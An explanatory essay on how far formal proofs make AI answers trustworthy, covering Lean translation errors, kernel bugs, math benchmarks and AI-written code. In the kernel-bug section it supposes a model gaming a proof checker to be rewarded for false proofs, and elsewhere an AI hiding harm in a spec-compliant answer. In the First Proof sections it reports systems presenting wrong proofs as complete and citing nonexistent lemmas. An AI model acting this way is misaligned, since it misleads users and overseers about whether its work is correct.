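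A mistranslated statement is more serious, because the proof then establishes the wrong thing. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta's paper, the systems had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who looked through these formalised statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked that the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. The complaint comes from a forum discussion and concerns one book, but it shows that Lean's acceptance of a statement is little evidence that the statement was translated correctly.

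Even a faithful statement can leave things out. AI agents wrote and verified a compression program called lean-zip, and one of its main theorems concerns decompressing data that the program itself has compressed. That theorem does not address damaged or malicious files. *who watches the watchers* describes bugs in the program that the proofs did not cover.

### Whether faithful translation is possible in general

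Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem for every program.

Their argument relies on definitions that may not define anything. Take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, and let n* be the smallest natural number n for which the equation

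p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. Let r = 1/(n* + 1). Suppose a textbook remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then n* doesn't exist and neither does r. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to refuse the sentence in that case, so it has to find out whether n* exists.

For k of at least nine, even determining whether the equation has a solution for a single n can be as hard as the halting problem. With a device that always answered such questions correctly, the translator could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found n*, but the search would never end if n* didn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that even with the device, no other method works for every polynomial either. They then construct more complicated definitions that are harder still, with no upper limit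 on the difficulty.

Lean doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses this function sets n* to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the textbook's remark.

The theorem rules out only a translator that always answers and is right about every definition of this kind. It doesn't make any particular text hard to translate, and two lines are still enough to specify sorting. Similarly, the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that insertion sort stops on every list. The theorem also allows a translator that sometimes replies that it can't tell, or one that writes "if n* exists" into the statement and leaves the reader to judge. It isn't a reason to prefer unverified answers, since a model that answers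 in ordinary language can overlook the same gap. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how often current systems mistranslate.

### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. The conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for nearly a century, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

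*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of the definitions of certain complicated data types. This let through an expression that broke Lean's rules, which a person or program could use to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Lean normally checks definitions before they reach the kernel and would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass that stage and send a definition straight to the kernel.

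On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

A second checker is supposed to catch errors like this. Slides from Lean (2026) list several kernels besides the official one and explain that a disagreement between independent kernels can expose a bug in either. One of them, nanoda, checked the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A second checker also helps less when it shares errors with the first. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault because its developers had adapted that part from the official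 kernel.

Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean can also display a misleading result when its kernel works properly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows check marks beside a very short, meaningless proof. The proof exploited a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text and relied on an added axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom appeared in the list of assumptions that Lean can print for any theorem, so a user who read the list could have noticed the problem.

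Kernel bugs matter more when AI systems write the proofs. A mathematician is very unlikely to write a malformed definition that the kernel accepts through an honest mistake. A model that tries millions of proofs with Lean as its grader might find such a definition, and training would then reward the false proof as much as a real one. According to release notes from Lean (2026), anyone guarding against malicious proofs should use the latest versions of both Lean and nanoda.

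### Proofs about the physical world

The checker can't test whether a proof's assumptions are true of the world. Suppose a formal proof shows that a program always returns the middle reading from three airspeed sensors. If at most one sensor fails, that reading is within the range of the working sensors' readings. But if ice blocks two sensors, the readings might be 90, 90 and 250 knots when the true speed is 250. The program correctly returns 90, so the flight computer uses the wrong speed.

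Proofs apply to systems with completely specified rules, and Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete set of rules. Even with perfect rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. In his example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal bugs, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was faulty. Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but he thinks the hardest work is writing the model and the specification beforehand.

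Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser example shows the difficulty. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* comes from within the group behind the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, though it doesn't represent the views of the whole group. It accepts that every model of the world is imperfect, but argues that a model can leave things out and still be safe to use, as long as its predictions are true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature.

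For the DNA synthesiser, the reply proposes comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. The machine would make the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid having to simulate the whole body. It would still require reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it wouldn't detect a gene that codes for a poison, because it checks only for cell entry.

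The reply also suggests proving less at a time, with a backup system like the one in the self-driving car design. Before each step, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still bring the system back to safety shortly afterwards, which avoids having to predict the distant future. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over.

Another worry is that a very capable AI system could hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. The reply proposes requiring a second proof that no other answer meets it. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything. But few specifications allow only one answer. For example, the specification for sorting allows only one output for each list, but countless programs meet it.

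The reply largely agrees with Dickson about chatbots. It argues that language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and predicts that the programme will work best where the science is well understood and outcomes aren't chaotic, as in electrical grids and supply chains. The two therefore disagree mainly about machines and infrastructure. For most of what people ask a chatbot, neither offers a specification that an answer could be proven to meet.

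### Where the remaining risk lies

If the specification, the checker and the assumptions are all sound, an answer with an accepted proof is right. The chance that it is wrong is therefore at most the sum of three others:

Pr[wrong] ≤ Pr[wrong specification] + Pr[checker error] + Pr[false assumption].

Nobody can precisely measure the chance that a proof's specification, checker or assumptions are wrong, so a proof doesn't provide a known failure rate of one in a billion. But many answers can share these parts, and people can inspect them closely.

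Suppose a bank has a model write 1,000 sorting functions, and 1% of them are wrong. Without proofs, the bank doesn't know which ones. Now suppose every function has a proof based on the same specification, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the specification is the only possible source of error, there is a 99% chance that all the functions are right. The bank can improve those odds by carefully reading the specification, which is only two lines long. But if the specification is wrong, all 1,000 functions may be wrong in the same way.

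A long proof needn't make this inspection harder. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who only wants to know whether that is true can read the formal statement and the list of axioms, and let the checker verify the proof. The statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem depends on many more definitions, so inspecting it takes an expert.

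Shared parts, such as Lean's kernel, are also easier to repair. Lean's developers have fixed the July bug, so anyone can run the corrected kernel on old proofs and reject any that relied on the bug, whereas retraining a model doesn't correct the answers it has already given.

Much of this advantage disappears if every request needs its own specification. Suppose a model translates 1,000 requests into specifications, gets 2% of them wrong, and then proves that an answer meets each one. About 20 of the proven answers solve the wrong problem, and the checker accepts them all. Users would have to read all 1,000 specifications to find them. That is much less work than reading 1,000 programs if each specification is two lines long, but the specification for a whole application could be almost as long as the code.

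## The evidence from mathematics, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is unusually well suited to formal verification because a theorem is generally much shorter than its proof. It also provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because AI systems have worked on similar problems with and without formal proofs.

### Two olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's 2024 entry wrote formal proofs, while the two best-known entries in 2025 wrote proofs in ordinary prose.

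| System | Proofs | Points out of 42 | Time | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Formal | 28 | Two to three days | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | Prose | 35 | Contest time | The olympiad's coordinators |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | Prose | 35 | Contest time | Three former medallists |

In 2024, Gowers and Myers applied the International Mathematical Olympiad's marking rules to proofs that software had already checked. Gemini's proofs in 2025 had not been checked this way, so nobody could be sure they were right until an expert had read them. The contest's coordinators marked them by the same criteria as the students' and confirmed that they were complete and correct. But the coordinators did not examine the model or the process that produced the proofs, as Google DeepMind acknowledged when it announced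 the result.

The informal systems scored higher and worked faster, but this doesn't show that Lean had held the earlier system back. The 2025 models benefited from another year of progress and faced different problems. Google DeepMind had also given Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. And the company Harmonic's system, which is built around Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems.

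Six problems are also too few to measure how often a model fails. Five correct proofs in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

### First Proof

Contest problems are written to be solved in a few hours with familiar techniques. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses questions that came up in their own work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten of these questions in February 2026. The mathematicians had already answered them, with proofs of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. They encrypted the answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

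The people who set this first batch of ten problems didn't call it a benchmark and set no marking scheme, but they did run their own trials. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently gave proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

OpenAI published ten attempts by an unreleased model, and its chief scientist said that at least six were probably correct. Within a week, the company had changed its assessment of one of the six, leaving at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff helped the model by suggesting that it retry promising strategies, asking for clearer arguments after experts had commented, and choosing the best of several attempts for some problems. The result therefore reflects the work of both the model and its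 supervisors. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. The organisers had first tried candidate problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and kept only those the models failed to solve, so the set was harder than a random sample of such questions.

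Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide up the work and check the results. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, Moonshot from UCLA and Momus from Princeton.

The systems produced 39 solutions, as a technical fault left ProofCouncil one short. Thirty experts reviewed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. Experts chose between minor and major revisions by considering whether a competent mathematician could be relied on to fix the error without anyone checking the correction.

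Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

Referees initially passed seven of the nine proofs ProofCouncil submitted and five of the ten from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. These counts subtract the two passes that the organisers later said each system had gained. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the best system at "six or seven". Moonshot passed on the first two problems, but referees rejected its answer to the third. They rejected Momus's answers to the first two, and its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted several parts of the run.

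The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest one. For that step, it might offer only the phrase "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. Lean would have rejected a proof with such a gap, but a human reader has to notice it, which is harder when the steps around it are written carefully.

The third problem shows both a good and a bad case. Take some weights that add up to 1 and keep each one independently with probability p. For which p is the total kept at least p with probability at least p? It isn't true for every p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two must survive, and the chance of that is

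3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. Moonshot's proof relied on a lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees could not find the lemma in the papers it cited, and they constructed a counterexample to it. ProofCouncil proved that the statement holds for certain values of p and fails for certain others. Its answer was incomplete, but so was the human one, which established the statement only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees passed it because what it claimed was correct.

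Momus made a different mistake on the first problem, where it tried to prove that something doesn't exist when it does. On the second, it admitted that its solution was partial, which is much less likely to mislead a user. ChatGPT's prompt, which OpenAI supplied, discouraged such admissions with the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". ChatGPT's five failures therefore don't show how often it would have declined if the prompt had invited it to.

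Even correct proofs had faults that Lean wouldn't detect. On the second problem, three systems adapted a published argument by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this.

### The third batch

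In October 2026, five systems tried ten more problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted no proof got 0. First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proof counted as correct if its scores averaged at least 0.5.

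| System | Models it used | Correct | Submitted, not judged correct | Not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The fourth column comes closest to a count of confident wrong answers. Some of the proofs in that column may have had gaps that an expert could repair, but a user would have received each one as an answer.

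The new scoring gave only a weak reason to decline. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof has a higher expected score than declining whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong. With the nine-point penalty in the earlier example, the proof would have to be more than 90% likely to be right.

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, was the only system to decline any problems. The answers it did submit were still not reliable, since two of the five fell short. ProofCouncil failed on only one problem in the batch, so it solved at least four of those that Siege declined.

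The ProofCouncil harness did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, but the MerLean harness, which also used Astra, did worse. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil and Astra differed on four problems, of which ProofCouncil solved three and Astra one. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to ProofCouncil would happen about 31% of the time (5/16). ProofCouncil's lead in the second batch makes luck a less likely explanation, although its developers had changed some of the models it used between the batches.

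With ten problems, the failure rates are very uncertain. One failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%. Combining the batches wouldn't give a better estimate, because the organisers changed the problem length and scoring between them, and most of the models were new.

Astra's proof on the problem that ProofCouncil failed to solve averaged 0.67 out of 1, so at least one referee did not give it full marks.

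Jiang and colleagues also ran Ansatz, their own harness, on both batches, and it recorded nine problems in each as fully solved. A language model made those judgements, so the figures aren't comparable with the referees' scores. In one version of the system, the agents that wrote intermediate results also reviewed them, and they rejected only three of 831. A fresh reviewer using the same model then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The 206 weren't a random sample, so 10% isn't an estimate for all the accepted results. Still, the second review shows how much the number of apparent successes can depend on the reviewer.

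### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, to which it had posed about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports the company's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

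Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his own in solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated. These first impressions, collected within three days of the release, are good evidence that the model can find deep arguments, but not of how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct.

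A withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) is compatible with a model that is usually wrong. Suppose the model wrote a proof for all 4,000 problems, only 800 were right, and OpenAI screened them with a checker that passed 90% of the right proofs and 0.1% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then have published about 720 right proofs and three wrong ones, an error rate of 0.4%, even though 80% of the model's proofs were wrong.

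The same collection could also come from a model that declined about 3,280 problems and was almost always right on the rest. The difference would matter to a user without such a checker, who would usually get a wrong proof from the first model. Telling the two models apart would require knowing what the model returned for the other problems and how OpenAI chose what to publish.

The 0.4% may also be far too low for the published manuscripts themselves, since a day is hardly long enough to read them. If experts had carefully checked only 36 manuscripts by then, and all three errors were in those, the error rate among the checked manuscripts would be about 8%.

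The three withdrawals can't show how much the Lean proofs helped. If withdrawals had nothing to do with formalisation, there would still be about a 20% chance (0.58³) that all three came from the 58% without Lean proofs. Results may also have been easier for the model to formalise in fields that Lean's library covers well, and those fields may have different error rates anyway.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the questions before they know the answers. First Proof does this on a small scale. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses conjectures randomly sampled from recent papers instead of successes selected by a company. Random sampling makes the success rate meaningful, but someone still has to determine which proofs are right.

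Some misleading claims involve no mathematical error. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the problem list, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Lean could have accepted all of those proofs, because it checks whether a theorem follows, not whether it is new. SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls the episode in an article on ten formalised results that OpenAI released in August 2026. Bloom considered those results "big news", but a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

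### Results delivered with Lean proofs

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, together with a Lean version. After Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions differ, OpenAI said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, who led that study, believes that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times. The theorem is therefore better supported than the written argument, because Lean has checked one proof and Hansen accepts that it proves the right statement, while the written argument still depends on human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, requires publication and a two-year wait before it recognizes a solution.

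On 26 October, OpenAI released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets containing a line segment of fixed length in every direction, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined, but it kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided whether they believed it. Until others can read the proof or check a formal version, the claim depends on OpenAI's word and the physicists' judgement.

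In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which would imply precise limits on how unevenly prime numbers are spread. The proof comes with about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

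As with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, experts need to read only the statement and the list of axioms. After July's kernel bug, they would be wise to run the proof through more than one checker. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* still treats the result as a claim awaiting scrutiny. Even if the proof survives that scrutiny, mathematicians may take years to understand why it works.

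A second proof appeared on the same day, 20 November. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a larger family of functions. Masullo had worked without AI. According to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent several months checking the draft and had so far judged it favourably. Eight hours after Vakil posted it, several mathematicians told him they had found errors with the help of AI models. Vakil would not vouch even for the proof's overall strategy.

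This case shows that careful human reading is fallible too, and that informal checking by AI can find errors an expert has missed. It wasn't a failure of peer review, because a draft is meant to be criticised. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees worked for years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify the whole proof, and Hales turned to formal verification.

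### Solving more problems and making fewer mistakes

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) breaks predictions about AI's mathematical ability into four parts: the tools, the research tasks they will do, their success rate, and the level of correctness. Most announcements of a solved problem specify the task but omit the success rate and the level of correctness.

Two rates help to separate ability from reliability:

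- Ability: Pr[the system delivers a correct answer].
- Reliability: Pr[the answer is correct | the system delivers one].

GPT-6 Astra answered every problem in the third batch of First Proof and got 70% right. Siege solved 30% of the problems, and 60% of the answers it gave were correct. At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind's formal systems solved four of six problems (67%), and all four proofs they delivered were correct. OpenAI's informal model solved five of six in 2025 and declined the other, so all the answers it gave were also correct, though the sample is tiny.

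The two perfect scores give users different grounds for trusting a new proof. A user of AlphaProof could rely on Lean's check, provided that people had translated the problem correctly. A user of OpenAI's informal model would have to find readers able to check each proof, or trust the model to decline problems it couldn't solve. Since 2024, training has made models able to solve far more problems, and apparently better at solving some of them without error, but in research mathematics the best systems still present wrong proofs as finished.

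Expert readers are also scarce. In the third batch, thirty experts spent two days on 45 solutions, about 1.3 working days of expert time per solution. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would take about 960 days of expert work, even if none were harder to check than a First Proof solution. If experts didn't have to read the proofs in the 42% of manuscripts with Lean proofs, about 560 days would remain, plus the time to check that each formal statement matches the claim in its manuscript.

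## Deployed systems: software and driving

Software companies are as short of expert readers as mathematicians are, but they deploy the code anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that have become part of the program).

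The engineers reached the target after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and people were checking a much smaller share of them.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

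The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that went through without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number that went through without human review grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a gradual one. They estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals, so the number of mistakes still grew.

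A reversal also requires someone to notice the mistake. If a model writes a sorting function that drops repeated values, nobody will reverse the change until someone finds that a transaction is missing, which takes longer when fewer people read the code.

An earlier Carnegie Mellon University study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), compared code from open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with code from similar projects that hadn't. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Warnings from static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by about 30% and code complexity rose by about 40%, and both increases lasted. A warning isn't necessarily a bug, but complex code is harder to check and change, and the researchers link the added complexity to the later slowdown.

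Some AI-assisted code elsewhere also gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it may come from a few prolific users. But the review rate for contributors whose work looked most automated fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

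People seem to take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. At the customer-support company, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

### Using models to find the bugs

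A company could also have models do the reading. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of how well this works on logic bugs, where a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four open-source projects containing 21 known bugs. The model had to submit an input that made the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one. In half of the trials, Anthropic also gave it the rule that the bug broke, called an invariant.

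| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | With the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which follows many inputs at once using algebra | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing, which tries huge numbers of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

The invariant is part of a specification. Supplying it raised the score of informal proof from 8 to 21, and without it the model missed almost half of the bugs. Much of the benefit of formal methods may therefore come from writing down what the code should do, even without a formal proof.

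Newer models find more of the bugs by reading the code without the invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the later models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives some evidence on them from a larger search. Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 they reviewed. The 1,900 probably weren't a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower. The model also overestimated the flaws' severity. It rated eight of 27 published flaws critical,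 but independent reviewers or the projects' maintainers agreed on only one. To exploit one of the other seven, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential, a requirement that isn't apparent from the source code.

Fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, but the backlog suggests that finding bugs after release doesn't protect users unless people have time to fix them.

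### Proofs for 123 libraries

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model should prove its code correct so that people don't have to review it. He would then prefer AI-written code to handwritten code, which has bugs of its own. A few years ago this was far from practical. In January 2024, Baldur, a language model that wrote whole proofs in the formal language Isabelle, proved nearly 66% of its test theorems when combined with another tool. Those theorems came from existing proof libraries.

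*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described proofs about software that people already use. Anthropic and Theorem, a startup that, according to VentureBeat, directs its verification effort to the most important parts of a program, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software.

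The researchers didn't have to write each specification from nothing, because fuzzing had already produced something close to one. To fuzz a library, developers write a small program, h, that passes an input to one of the library's functions. The fuzzer runs h on as many inputs as it can and watches for crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into statements of roughly this form:

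for every input x that meets the stated conditions, running h on x does not crash.

Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, checked them. They cover 239 entry points, the places where outside data can enter a library. Their total length is 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or about 750,000 lines per entry point. As with the long proofs in mathematics, a cautious user would read only the 239 specifications and the machine description that all the proofs rely on.

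The work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer can try almost none of the 2 to the power of about 500 million inputs of that size, while a proof covers them all. Other bugs included a counter that could fall below zero and cause the program to write data outside its allotted memory, and a way around a limit on file transfers. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

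The proofs are about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler. This also helps with bugs in the supporting code that a verified program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes found such a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run. Anthropic's proofs cover statically linked programs, which contain all the library code they use, so the proofs would cover the code containing a bug like that.

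But these instructions are for RISC-V processors. Most servers use x86 processors and most phones use ARM, and compiling the same library for them produces different instructions. The proofs also assume that the program does only one thing at a time, and they use a model of Linux, not Linux itself.

The larger gap is between not crashing and being correct. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, and neither would the sorting function that drops repeats. The project proves a property that almost all software should have, so it largely avoids having to specify what each program should do. This proof is still very valuable because many serious attacks start with a memory error. Metz reports that several startups, including Axiom and Logical Intelligence, hope to verify much more of how applications behave, but that training AI to do this is considerably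 harder than training it on mathematics.

Some code still can't be verified, even for simple properties. In a contest to verify the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, an automatic tool had to skip more than 9,600 generic functions, which work on many types of data. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* also lists unsolved challenges in code that does several things at once.

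Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem, whose employer AdaCore sells proof tools, had proved correct seven years earlier. Nobody had changed the code, but the latest version of the proof tool no longer accepted the proof because it searches for proofs differently. Repairing the proof would have taken Ochem several days, so he put it off for years before giving the job to an AI agent. If agents can do this reliably, one of the main running costs of verified software will fall, and a company could ask for a new proof whenever its code changes.

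### Driving without a complete specification

Unlike a program crash, safe driving has no exact definition, and a reasonable rule can cause harm in a situation its designers didn't foresee. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to many collisions, but a proof that the car always did so after a side impact would not have prevented the dragging.

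Developers differ in how much they leave to a trained network. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into steering and braking. Tesla released such a system for city streets in 2024 and claimed it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The British company Wayve also builds its system around an end-to-end network.

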